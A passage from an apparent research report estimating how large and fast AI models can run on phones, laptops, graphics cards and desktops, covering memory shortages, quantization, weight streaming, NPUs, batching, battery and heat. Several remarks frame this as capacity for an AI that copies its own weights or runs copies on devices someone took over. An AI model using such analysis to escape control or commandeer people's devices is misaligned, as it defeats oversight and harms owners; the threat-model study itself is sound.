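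A few kinds of desktop, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark and PCs built around AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, have 128 GB of unified memory, which the CPU and graphics processor share, as in a phone. In 2025, Apple sold a version of its Mac Studio with 512 GB that cost nearly $10,000. People buy such machines to run large models at home, so the owners are unusually likely to already have suitable software, but the machines are rare.

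The table below gives rough limits on model size for each kind of device, assuming 4.5 bits per weight and a quarter of the free memory reserved for the cache and buffers.

| Device | Memory | Held by system and apps (assumed) | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level phone | 4 GB | 2.5 GB | 2 billion parameters |
| Mid-range phone | 8 GB | 4 GB | 5 billion |
| High-end phone | 12 GB | 4 GB | 10 billion |
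| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | 6 GB | 13 billion |
| Higher-end laptop | 32 GB | 6 GB | 35 billion |
| Common graphics card | 8 GB | 1 GB | 9 billion |
| Better graphics card | 16 GB | 1 GB | 20 billion |
| Top graphics card | 32 GB | 1 GB | 41 billion |
| Unified-memory desktop | 128 GB | 8 GB | 160 billion |

Someone who took over a device could run a somewhat larger model by closing all its apps, though the owner would soon notice. On a 12 GB phone, freeing another 2 GB this way would raise the limit from about 10 billion parameters to 13 billion.

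### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makers can use the same wafers to produce HBM for AI chips or low-power memory for phones. In December 2025 IDC called this a zero-sum game and warned that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest makers, might have moved capacity to AI permanently. AI companies' servers need far more memory per machine than phones or PCs, and makers earn higher margins on that memory. Servers also use phone-type memory, and according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's forecasts, makers are still shifting supplies of it toward AI and servers.

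IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the costs of DRAM and flash storage had risen more than 300% in a year. Earlier in that rise, Notebookcheck, citing TrendForce, reported that the cost of 8 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage had tripled since the first quarter of 2025. TrendForce expected memory and storage to go from 10–15% of the cost of producing an average phone to 30–40%.

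Phone makers have charged more, accepted lower profits, installed less memory and stopped selling the cheapest models. Forecasts of phone sales have fallen with each new round of price increases. In December 2025, IDC's more pessimistic scenario was a 5.2% fall in phone shipments in 2026. Two months later, IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) forecast a fall of 12.9%, followed by growth of 1.9% in 2027. IDC revised its 2026 forecast in May to a fall of 13.9%, and in August to a fall of 16.7%.

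IDC's latest forecast, from December 2026, is slightly better for 2026 and much worse for 2027. It expects smartphone shipments to fall 14% to 1.09 billion in 2026 and another 12.6% to 953 million in 2027, as Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports. The improvement for 2026 fits third-quarter shipments, which fell 22% according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), while the August forecast had been for a fall of 27.2% over the second half of the year. IDC forecasts that PC shipments will fall 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, which would be the lowest total since 2005.

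Counterpoint is less pessimistic about 2027. It forecasts that smartphone sales will fall another 6% that year and then grow 6% in 2028, which would still leave them about 14% below 2025 (ETV Bharat, *Smartphones Sales To Fall Again In 2027*, 2026). Sales may not return to their 2025 level until 2030.

### Why average memory is still rising

Manufacturers have cut or frozen the memory in many phones. In February, IDC gave the example of a phone that might have had 12 GB a year earlier and would now launch with 8 GB at the same price. According to TrendForce, 12 GB is becoming standard for high-end phones while 16 GB versions become less common, mid-range phones are going back to 8 GB, and entry-level phones mostly have about 4 GB. Counterpoint Research found that most flagship phones have kept the same amount of memory as in 2025.

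TrendForce still expects average memory per phone to rise by 10% in 2026. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 2Q26* attributes the increase to lower production of cheap phones and the discontinuation of the smallest memory chips. When makers stop selling phones with 2 or 3 GB, the average rises even if no other phone gains any memory.

The average memory of new phones could rise just because fewer cheap phones are sold. Makers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to ship about 180 million in 2027. It expects shipments of more expensive phones to rise only from 737 million to 773 million. If the cheap phones average 5 GB and the others 9.6 GB in both years, the overall average rises from 7.7 to 8.7 GB, while the total memory in new phones falls by 15%.

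That calculation probably overstates the rise in the average. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30%, so some phones that cost $190 in 2025 will cost over $200 in 2027 with no more memory. A rising average during the shortage also doesn't mean more people can run larger models. The number of new phones with 8 GB or more may hardly change, and some buyers will keep their 4 GB phones for longer.

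PC makers have less freedom to cut memory. TrendForce (2025) noted that they could not quickly reduce memory in budget notebooks below what the processors and operating systems require. IDC still expected some basic PCs to have less memory, and warned that this would limit which models they could run locally and how much text those models could handle. The timing is unfortunate for on-device AI because manufacturers were adding NPUs to laptops just as the memory they need became expensive.

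### Memory per device to 2030

Most forecasts have the shortage easing in the second half of 2028, but devices may not benefit immediately. IDC says new factories will serve AI and servers first. IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026), which covers the same forecast, reports that long-term supply agreements already run to 2030 or 2031. Gangwar cites industry sources who expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

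TrendForce's projection of average phone memory covers 2026, so any figure for 2030 is an extrapolation. If the average reaches 9 GB in 2028, mainly because cheap phones disappear, and then grows by 5 to 10% a year, new phones in 2030 would average about 10 to 11 GB. The average might stay near 9 GB if memory supplies remain tight until 2030, or it could reach 12 GB if the shortage ends early. If the average had kept growing by 1 GB a year, as it did in 2025, it would have passed 13 GB by the end of 2030.

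Phones in use would again have less memory than new ones. Most would have been bought between 2026 and 2030, which suggests an average of about 9 GB. With 4 GB set aside for the system and apps, such a phone could run a model of 6 or 7 billion parameters. The average phone in use today has 7 GB and can run a model of about 4 billion.

A lighter operating system could also free some memory. TrendForce notes that phone brands are working with app developers to reduce how much memory apps use. If this saved 1 GB on an 8 GB phone, its owner could run a model with about 1.3 billion more parameters. But the brands are doing this so they can sell phones with less memory, which would cancel the gain.

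A reasonable guess is that 16 GB will still be typical for laptops in 2030 and 32 GB will be common in more expensive ones. IDC expects the average PC price to rise by another 15.7% in 2027 and fall by only 2.3% in 2028. At 227 million sales a year, replacing the 1.5 billion PCs in use would take more than six years, so many of today's 8 GB machines will still be running.

Memory is shifting from phones and PCs to data centers. Mediasat reports that multiyear contracts and AI orders take up about half of memory makers' available capacity. Extending the 2025 trend to 2030 would therefore overestimate device capacity and might underestimate data center capacity.

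### Quantization below 4 bits

Storing weights in fewer bits is the easiest way to fit a larger model into the same memory, but it increases rounding error. A weight can take 16 different values with 4 bits, 8 with 3 bits and 4 with 2 bits. If the weights in one group lie between −0.8 and 0.8 and the available values are evenly spaced across that range, the largest rounding error is about 0.05 with 4 bits, 0.11 with 3 bits and 0.27 with 2 bits, which is a third of the largest weight in the group.

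The scale factors also reduce the savings. With one for every 32 weights, going from 4 bits to 2 cuts the actual size from 4.5 bits per weight to 2.5, or by 44% instead of half. Sharing each scale factor among more weights saves memory but makes rounding less accurate. Quantizing the weights also doesn't shrink the KV cache, which on a phone can take up nearly as much memory as the model.

With limited memory, a device's owner has to choose between a small model at high precision and a larger one at low precision. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer compared such combinations in *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022), using models of up to 176 billion parameters at 3 to 16 bits per weight. For a given total number of bits, 4 bits per weight almost always gave the best accuracy. For instance, a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits usually beats one with 4 billion at 8 bits. At 3 bits, the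 extra parameters no longer made up for the accuracy lost to rounding.

Newer methods have made 3-bit and even 2-bit models more usable, for example by keeping the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Large models generally tolerate low precision better than small ones, so this helps desktop owners more than phone owners, whose devices can hold only small models. Mistral Large 4 would take about 460 GB at 3 bits, including scale factors, so it could fit on the 512 GB Mac Studio, which cannot hold it at 4 bits.

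Developers can avoid much of the loss by training a model with low-precision weights from the start. In Microsoft's BitNet models, most weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each of these weights needs about 1.58 bits, so 4 billion of them would take 0.8 GB, compared with 2.25 GB for the usual 4-bit version. If this worked equally well for larger models, an 8 GB phone could hold about 15 billion parameters. However, the developer must choose this format before an expensive training run. A person who downloads an ordinary model, or an AI that copies its own weights, cannot cheaply convert the weights to this format.

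### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models save time rather than memory. A 30-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active parameters takes the same 17 GB as an ordinary model of that size, but the processor reads only a tenth as much for each token.

Mixture-of-experts models suit machines with plenty of relatively slow memory. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active for each token. At roughly 4 bits per parameter, the model takes about 60 GB, which fits comfortably on a 128 GB desktop, and generating each token requires reading only about 2.5 GB.

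On a phone, memory runs out before speed becomes the main problem. A mixture-of-experts model is usually less capable than an ordinary model of the same total size, because each token passes through fewer of its weights. A 12 GB phone would therefore often give better answers, though more slowly, with an ordinary model that fills the available memory. Developers of the strongest open-weight models have moved to mixtures with hundreds of billions of parameters, which has made these models cheaper to run in data centers but harder to fit on consumer devices.

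A PC with a graphics card can split a mixture-of-experts model between two memories. The parts that every token uses stay on the card, and the experts go in main memory, where the CPU runs them. A PC with a 16 GB card and 64 GB of main memory could hold a model of about 100 billion parameters this way, but the experts would run at the speed of main memory, which is several times slower than the card's.

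### Streaming weights from flash storage

Phones and laptops have far more storage than memory. Flagship phones come with up to 1 TB of flash, enough to store Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits. Storage is growing despite the shortage, partly because of AI. DRAMeXchange reports that TrendForce projects average phone storage will grow 4.8% in 2026, and that the AI models on high-end phones from brands such as Apple and Huawei need 40 to 60 GB of storage.

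Streaming a model's weights from storage is slow, because fast phone storage can supply about 4 GB a second, while a phone's memory can supply about 60. A model with 47 billion parameters takes up at least 23.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Reading all of that from storage would take about 6 seconds per token, so a program that streams weights has to avoid reading most of them for each token.

*LLM in a Flash* (Apple, 2023) describes a way to run a model larger than a device's memory by keeping the weights in flash storage and loading them as needed. In some models, most of the units in a layer output zero for any given token, so the program can predict which ones will and skip their weights. It also keeps in memory the weights that recent tokens used, since the next token will probably need many of them again, and it stores related weights side by side so that it can read them in larger blocks.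 With this method, models up to twice the size of the available memory ran 4 to 5 times as fast as with simple loading on a CPU, and 20 to 25 times as fast on a GPU.

PowerInfer-2, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applied similar ideas to phones in 2024. It generated 11.68 tokens a second with a 47-billion-parameter model, which is several times too large for an ordinary phone's memory. That is faster than the assumed human speed of 8.3 tokens a second, and Zou and colleagues still cited it in 2026 as impressive for a phone.

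The result depends heavily on skipping weights. At 11.68 tokens a second, each token takes 86 milliseconds. Storage that reads 4 GB a second can deliver 0.34 GB in that time, about 1.5% of the model. The phone must have skipped the other 98.5% or already had it in memory. This was easier because the researchers used a mixture-of-experts model that developers had retrained to produce many more zeros, so each token used only about 4 billion parameters. The phone also had up to 24 GB of memory, about three times the average for new phones, so it could keep much of the model there.

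Most current models do not have so many zeros, and retraining them takes time and computing power. Among these models, streaming works best with mixtures of experts, but a trillion-parameter mixture is still too large for an ordinary laptop. Suppose it has 35 billion active parameters, which take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits, and the laptop's storage reads 7 GB a second. Reading them all would take 2.5 seconds per token. To generate 8.3 tokens a second, the laptop could read at most 0.84 GB per token from storage, so at least 95% of the active weights would already have to be in memory, but a 32 GB laptop can hold only about 5% of the whole model.

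The laptop would run faster than that comparison suggests, because some of the active weights are the same for every token and can stay in memory, and some experts are used much more often than others, so they can stay there too. If memory supplied three quarters of the active weights, the laptop would produce about 1.6 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a job that can run overnight, but too slow to meet the earlier definition of a capable instance. Output would rise in proportion to the drive's read speed, so a drive twice as fast would bring the laptop to about 3 tokens a second.

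Streaming also makes it less attractive to run several copies on one device. Different texts use different experts, so each added copy competes for the same small space in memory and requires more reading from storage. Streaming can therefore let a device run one model a few times larger than its memory, at a useful speed if the model suits the method, but the hundreds of gigabytes of storage in a phone cannot substitute for memory.

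## How fast a device runs a model, and what heat and battery allow

A good phone can generate at most about 30 tokens a second with a model of 4 billion parameters and about 15 with a model of 8 billion. Memory bandwidth sets those limits, and a faster NPU does little to raise them. A phone that generates text continuously slows down within minutes as it heats up, and it empties its battery in three or four hours. Data-center chips avoid much of the bandwidth limit by generating many streams of text at once. With a small model, one H100 can match the output of nearly 800 phones, although it reads memory only 56 times as fast as one phone.

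### The bandwidth ceiling

Since the processor must read all the active weights and the KV cache for every token it writes, the highest possible decode speed for one stream is:

maximum tokens a second = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + bytes of KV cache)

The table below applies this to a phone that reads 60 GB a second, with 4-bit weights and a text so short that the cache is negligible.

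| Active parameters | Size at 4 bits | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 GB | 30 tokens a second |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 15 tokens a second |
| 49 billion | 24.5 GB | 2.4 tokens a second |

No phone has enough memory for a model with 49 billion active parameters, whether it is an ordinary model of that size or a mixture of experts with many more parameters in total. Even with enough memory, a phone would generate less than a third of the 8.3 tokens a second assumed earlier for human thinking. To reach that speed, it would need more than 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

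The maximum speed falls as the text gets longer. The 4-billion-parameter model in the previous section needs 147 KB of cache per token, so after 10,000 tokens the phone must read about 1.5 GB of cache along with the 2 GB of weights for each new token. This lowers the maximum from 30 tokens a second to 17.

Good software already comes close to the speed limit set by memory bandwidth. Cai and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a Xiaomi 15's CPU at 13.2 tokens a second. The weights and their scale factors take up about 3.9 GB, which limits decoding to 15 tokens a second. Developers can therefore make a model of this size decode only slightly faster unless they reduce the bytes read per token.

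### What the NPU is good for

Cai and colleagues tested the Xiaomi 15, a flagship phone from 2024 with 16 GB of memory and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite chip. They first tested its hardware with small programs that streamed large blocks of data from memory or repeated simple multiplications, then ran whole models with prompts and answers of 256 tokens. They cooled the phone's battery below 28°C before each test, turned off the screen and network, and averaged at least three runs. The phone never got hot enough to slow down, so the results show its best performance.

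The NPU reads memory directly at about 40 GB/s, compared with up to 60 GB/s for the CPU and GPU. A copying engine can also move data at 74 GB/s into a small memory on the NPU, which the NPU then reads at 109 GB/s. A program that alternates between copying and reading gets about 44 GB/s overall. Copying the next block while the NPU works on the current one could bring the rate close to 74 GB/s, but programmers have to arrange this overlap separately for each operation.

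The NPU performed arithmetic at about 16 TOPS, compared with less than 0.4 for the CPU. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (Wang, Sun and Ren, 2026) lists the same chip at 65 TOPS, a rating from a specification website and about four times the measured speed. If other phone NPUs fall as far short of their ratings, and the H100 does not, the earlier total for phones of 19 million H100-equivalents is too high.

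The speeds below are the Xiaomi 15's best on each processor with the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column assumes that the phone would read a long prompt as fast as a short one, which is somewhat optimistic.

| Processor | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer | Time to read 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 58 tokens/s | 13.2 tokens/s | 171 seconds |
| GPU | 142 tokens/s | 12.7 tokens/s | 71 seconds |
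| NPU | 1,021 tokens/s | 13.6 tokens/s | 10 seconds |

The NPU has over 40 times the CPU's arithmetic speed, which makes it about 17 times as fast at reading prompts (prefill) but only 3% faster at writing. An AI agent that works through long documents or web pages would therefore benefit greatly from the NPU, while one that reasons at length before acting would hardly benefit. Using the NPU for prefill is already common in industry and research, according to *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025). Zou and colleagues note that most commercial systems rely on the NPU, partly because heavy GPU use can interfere with drawing the screen.

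The model also lost quality when it ran at these speeds on the NPU, where the software rounded the intermediate values of the calculation to 16-bit integers and the cache to 8 bits. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 20% higher than on the CPU.

With smaller models, the NPU decodes much more slowly than the CPU. On the Xiaomi 15, a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 54 tokens a second on the CPU and at most 33 on the NPU. This is partly because the CPU has to send the NPU its work piece by piece. Generating one token takes about 533 operations. Many of them need only 1 to 3 microseconds of computation, but each round trip between the two processors takes 20 to 30 microseconds. If every operation needed its own round trip, these would add about 13 milliseconds per token and limit the phone to about 75 tokens a second, even if the computation took no time.

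Newer chips show the same imbalance. Over three successive generations of Qualcomm's flagship chip, the NPU ratings that Wang and colleagues list nearly doubled, from 45 to 65 to 89 TOPS. Over the same generations, the fastest decode speed that Cai and colleagues measured with the 7-billion-parameter model rose 44%, from 11.7 to 13.6 to 16.8 tokens a second.

### Batching in a data center and on a phone

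Batching helps a server even with a small model. Suppose an H100 runs a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, and each stream holds 2,000 tokens of text. In a typical model of this size, each stream's cache takes 0.26 GB. With one stream, the chip reads 4.26 GB per token and can generate up to 786 tokens a second. With 100 streams, it reads about 30 GB per step and completes 111 steps a second. Each stream still gets 111 tokens a second, and the total is about 11,000, or 14 times the output with one stream. This uses less than a tenth of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. The gain is smaller than in Dean's example because the caches account for most of what the chip reads.

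A phone usually answers one person at a time, so most of its NPU is idle during decode. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* explains that the Qualcomm matrix unit multiplies blocks of 32 rows by 32 columns, and decoding one stream fills only one of the 32 rows. A phone with enough tasks could fill the other rows by decoding more streams at once, in principle with no extra time on the matrix unit.

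The researchers tested this on three phones with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Total tokens per second rose with each increase in batch size up to 16 streams, but less than in proportion to the number of streams. One bottleneck was the last step in generating each token, when the model scores every word fragment in its vocabulary. They ran that step on the CPU because the NPU could not address enough memory, and with 16 streams it took about half of the total time. They expect better results if the step can move to the NPU.

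Researchers used spare NPU capacity to run several attempts at the same math problem in parallel, then had another model pick the best one. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that made eight attempts was about as accurate as a 3-billion-parameter model that made one, and used less energy. Spare NPU capacity can therefore make a small model more accurate on problems where a program can recognize a good answer. Using that capacity for separate tasks would instead let the device do more work at the small model's usual accuracy.

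### Checking guessed tokens

Idle capacity can also speed up a single stream. In speculative decoding, a small draft model quickly predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. The main model keeps the tokens before the first wrong one and replaces that one with the correct token. If all the predictions are right, it adds one more token. Output quality stays the same, and the phone can generate several tokens each time it reads the main model's weights.

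Suppose the main model has 8 billion parameters, the draft model has half a billion, and each token the draft model guesses has a 70% chance of being right. On a phone that reads memory at 60 GB/s, guessing four tokens takes about 17 milliseconds and reading the main model once takes 67. Each round produces 2.8 tokens on average. If the main model can check five positions in the time it takes to generate one token, the speed rises from 15 tokens a second to 33. If checking takes twice as long, it rises only to about 18.

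Phones are probably closer to the slower case than servers are. *Lever* (2026), which describes a system for speculative decoding on phones, points out that mobile processors can do less work in parallel, which reduces the benefit of checking several tokens at once. NPUs also usually run programs compiled in advance for a fixed input size, but the number of useful guesses keeps changing.

### Diffusion language models

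A diffusion language model is a more direct way to use an idle NPU. It starts with a block of blank positions, often 32, and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the highest-confidence predictions and repeats until the block is full. Each step involves large matrix multiplications, which suit an NPU, and can finalize several tokens.

Wang and colleagues ran LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on a phone with the same chip as the Xiaomi 15. With their software, LLaDA was up to 3.9 times as fast as an ordinary model of equal size. It took 16.1 seconds to write 128 tokens in answer to math problems, compared with 607 seconds on the CPU. On an older phone with a slower NPU, the ordinary model was faster.

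The phone took 16.1 seconds to read the prompt and produce 128 tokens, or about 8 tokens a second. Cai and colleagues got 13 tokens a second from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on the same chip, which would produce 128 tokens in under 10 seconds after reading the prompt. LLaDA's speed advantage over an ordinary model may therefore depend on how well the researchers tuned the ordinary model. LLaDA solved 43.5% of the math problems, compared with about 30% for Llama 3, the ordinary model in the comparison, but it scored 49.5% on a test of common sense, where Llama 3 scored at least 60%.

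The time per step shows more about idle capacity. One step took 478 milliseconds with 32 tokens, 862 with 64 and 1,532 with 128. Reading the weights takes only about 75 milliseconds at 60 GB/s, so the phone spent most of each step on other work. Doubling the tokens from 32 to 64 made a step 1.8 times as long, which means the software had already used nearly all the spare capacity at 32 tokens.

The same timings give a rough estimate for ordinary models. If each of the 32 tokens belonged to a separate stream, the phone would write 67 tokens a second in total, about five times its single-stream speed, but each stream would get only 2. With 128 streams, the total would be 84 tokens a second. Even if the phone could split the 67 tokens a second among fewer streams without losing speed, it could run only eight streams at 8.3 tokens a second each.

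Better software could raise these figures. A step with 32 tokens used only about 1 of the 16 TOPS that Cai and colleagues measured, and their prefill speed of 1,021 tokens a second shows that the NPU can do much more when users accept lower quality. But the phone would still need memory for every stream's cache. A 12 GB phone with an 8-billion-parameter model has room for about a dozen streams of 2,000 tokens, or fewer if the tasks are longer.

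### Energy per token and battery life

Cai and colleagues measured energy use with the counters built into the chip of a OnePlus 15, a 2025 flagship phone. Generating one token on the CPU took about 0.44 joules with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 joules with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Running the larger model at 14.3 tokens a second drew 6.3 watts.

A large phone battery stores about 19 watt-hours, or 68,000 joules. That is enough for:

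68,000 J ÷ 0.44 J per token ≈ 155,000 tokens

At 14.3 tokens a second, the battery would last three hours. The smaller model would generate about 700,000 tokens in three and a half hours. The true figures are lower because the counters leave out the screen and other parts of the phone.

Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, measured battery use directly. An iPhone 16 Pro lost 5% of its charge in about 11 minutes while writing 20 essays of 819 tokens each with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a full battery would last a little under four hours and produce about 330,000 tokens. The battery reading is coarse, but the result is close to the calculation above.

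By Epoch's measure of thinking speed, a human working day is equivalent to 240,000 tokens. Generating that many with the 7-billion-parameter model would use about one and a half full phone charges. Generating the METR-based estimate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens would use between 5 and 50 charges. A phone could not do a day's computer work on battery power even if the model were good enough, so only phones on a charger matter much for sustained work. The electricity is cheap, since a phone that draws 6 watts all day uses about 0.14 kilowatt-hours.

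A model uses much less energy to read text than to write it. On the OnePlus 15's NPU, the 7-billion-parameter model used 0.007 joules per prompt token, about a sixtieth of what it used per written token. The efficiency NPUs are known for disappears in decode, when the model writes text. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qualcomm's software on the NPU used over three times as much energy per written token as the open-source program llama.cpp on the CPU.

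Phones' default settings waste a good deal of this energy. Cai and colleagues roughly halved the energy per token of a 1-billion-parameter model by fixing the CPU at a lower clock speed, which made the model only 13% slower. Zou and colleagues also lowered clock speeds, and cut the combined power of a phone's NPU and memory by 44% while the phone still generated more than 10 tokens a second. The number of tokens per joule rose by 38%, so the phone must have become about 23% slower. Their method saved at most 11% for the whole device, because the rest of the phone uses energy too.

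### Heat

A phone has no fan and can shed only a few watts of heat through its case. Zou and colleagues found that the back of a phone running at top clock speeds passed 42°C, their limit for comfort, within 100 seconds and 45°C within 200 seconds. When phones get too hot, they lower their clock speeds or pause the work.

Tummalapalli and colleagues measured how much speed phones lose by having several devices write the same long essay 20 times, with one-second pauses in between. The iPhone 16 Pro started at 40.5 tokens a second, dropped to about 25 by the fourth essay and ended at 23.7, a loss of 41%. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost only 15%, but its top speed was 12.2 tokens a second, and the researchers had kept its screen off and limited the length of its text to prevent overheating. Earlier runs with fewer restrictions had forced the GPU down to its lowest clock speed.

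Heat slows a phone even when it is plugged in. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes training runs on a plugged-in phone that started at 166 tokens a second, fell to between 83 and 89, mostly within minutes, and never recovered. Pausing for three seconds after each step cut the time for the next step from 5.2 seconds to 3.6, but the phone completed over 20% fewer steps per hour. Training works the processor harder than generating text does, so it may also cause a larger slowdown, though this one is close to the iPhone's.

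A phone that starts at 13.6 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model settles at roughly 7 to 12 if it loses 15% to 50% of its speed. That range includes the assumed human thinking speed of 8.3 tokens a second. A good phone can therefore keep about one stream of such a model running at human speed, with little capacity to spare.

Laptops have fans, so heat slows them less. In the same essay test, a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 graphics processor generated about 132 tokens a second without slowing down, five and a half times the speed of the hot iPhone. It drew 34 watts, which would empty its battery in two to three hours. The test also included a small NPU attached to a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. That device drew less than 2 watts and never slowed down, but its slow memory limited it to 6.9 tokens a second despite a rating of 40 TOPS.

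### Phones, laptops, graphics cards and data-center chips compared

The table below applies the bandwidth formula to a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits and 2,000 tokens of text in each stream. The speeds are calculated upper limits, and real systems run somewhat slower. Energy per token is the power divided by the calculated speed. For graphics processors and the H100, the power is the maker's limit, and decoding a single stream may use less.

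| Device | Memory bandwidth | Streams | Total tokens a second | Power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good phone | 60 GB/s | 1 | 14 | 6 W | 0.4 J |
| Thin laptop (assumed) | 120 GB/s | 1 | 28 | 25 W | 0.9 J |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 | 192 GB/s | 1 | 45 | 75 W | 1.7 J |
| Desktop card (RTX 5090) | 1,792 GB/s | 1 | 421 | 575 W | 1.4 J |
| Desktop card (RTX 5090) | 1,792 GB/s | 50 | 5,200 | 575 W | 0.11 J |
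| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 1 | 786 | 700 W | 0.9 J |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 100 | 11,000 | 700 W | 0.06 J |

When each device runs a single stream, a phone uses less energy per token than any of the larger machines. But an H100 batching 100 streams uses about a seventh of the phone's energy per token, not counting the rest of the server and its cooling.

A top desktop graphics card can also run dozens of streams, because it has 32 GB of memory and fast arithmetic. Running 50 streams, one card matches about 370 phones, so it is much closer to a data-center chip than to a phone. The owner of a gaming PC rarely needs 50 streams, but someone using it to run copies of an AI would need them.

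Batching also changes the earlier comparison between phones and H100s. By memory bandwidth alone, a billion good phones match 18 million H100s. If each phone runs one stream and each H100 runs 100, a billion phones match only about 1.3 million H100s and draw about 6 gigawatts, compared with 0.9 gigawatts for the H100s. If each phone could produce five times as much output by running several streams, a billion would match about 6 million H100s, but only for a model that fits on a phone and only until the phones got hot.

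## What the models that fit on devices can do

Phone-size models in 2026 score about as well on tests of knowledge and science as the strongest models of roughly two years earlier, but they fail most tasks that take many steps. Desktop-size models match the strongest models of about a year earlier. Developers keep getting the same scores out of smaller models, and if that continues, an ordinary laptop could reach the test scores of today's best models around 2029. It is much less certain that the laptop could do the same work as those models, because most of the evidence comes from short questions.

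### Scores of current models

Google's Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from April 2026, has versions for almost every kind of device. Google designed the two smallest, E2B and E4B, for phones, according to its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*. The names refer to "effective" sizes of 2 and 4 billion parameters, but the E2B file is 2.58 GB, more than twice what 2 billion parameters need at 4 bits. Google measured E2B at about 50 tokens a second on recent flagship phones.

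The table below gives scores on four tests, taken from Google DeepMind's model card. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has competitive programming problems. In Tau2-bench, the model plays a customer-service agent that talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes them with software tools. The last row adds OpenAI's GPT-5, with scores from Epoch AI.

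| Model | Smallest usual device | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | phone | 60.0% | 43.4% | 44.0% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | phone | 69.4% | 58.6% | 52.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16 GB laptop | 77.2% | 78.8% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B (4B active) | 32 GB laptop | 82.6% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 68.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32 GB graphics card | 85.2% | 84.3% | 80.0% | 76.9% |
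| GPT-5 (August 2025) | data center | 87% | 85% | – | – |

Size matters more for agent tasks than for knowledge questions. From E2B to 31B, the MMLU-Pro score rises by less than half, while the Tau2-bench score triples. But small models can improve at agent tasks quickly. Google DeepMind reports that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, from March 2025, scores 6.6% on the retail part of Tau2-bench, while Gemma 4 E4B, which fits on a phone, scores 57.5%.

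Gemma 4 31B comes within two points of GPT-5 on the two tests for which both models have scores. These results understate the difference between the models, because scores near the top of a test leave little room for a stronger model to score higher.

The gap in coding was wider in April 2026. Neoteric (2026), a blog, compared two models released that month on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which takes about 15 GB at 4 bits, fixed 77.2% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 87.6%. Neoteric reports that the gap between the best closed model and the best one for a single graphics card had been more than 25 points a year earlier. The bugs and their fixes are public, though, so either model's training data may include some of the answers.

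Most phone owners use the model that came with their phone, such as Google's Gemini Nano or Apple's built-in model, and few download another. The 2025 version of Apple's model had about 3 billion parameters. Both companies use these models mainly for short tasks like summarizing messages or rewriting a paragraph.

### How far devices trail the frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, from July 2025, scored 53 on an index that combines several tests, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024.

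Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. One possible example in its data is Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a phone-size model from August 2025. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini 11 months earlier, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a level that frontier models in Epoch's data had passed by February 2024. Tuning could explain this, but so could the model's size, because small models can learn to reason but have less room to store broad knowledge.

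Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. It also described open models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people. That is true of small models, but the conclusion about frontier capabilities depends on a graphics card that cost up to $2,500. If 10 million people own a card with 24 GB of memory or more, as assumed earlier, the lag of less than a year applies to well under 1% of PCs.

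Newer data suggest that the lag on such a card was still about a year in early 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives Qwen 3.5 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters from February 2026, a score of 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6 at the end of March 2025, 11 months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for Qwen runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months. Gemma 4 31B shows a similar lag, with scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro's from about a year before.

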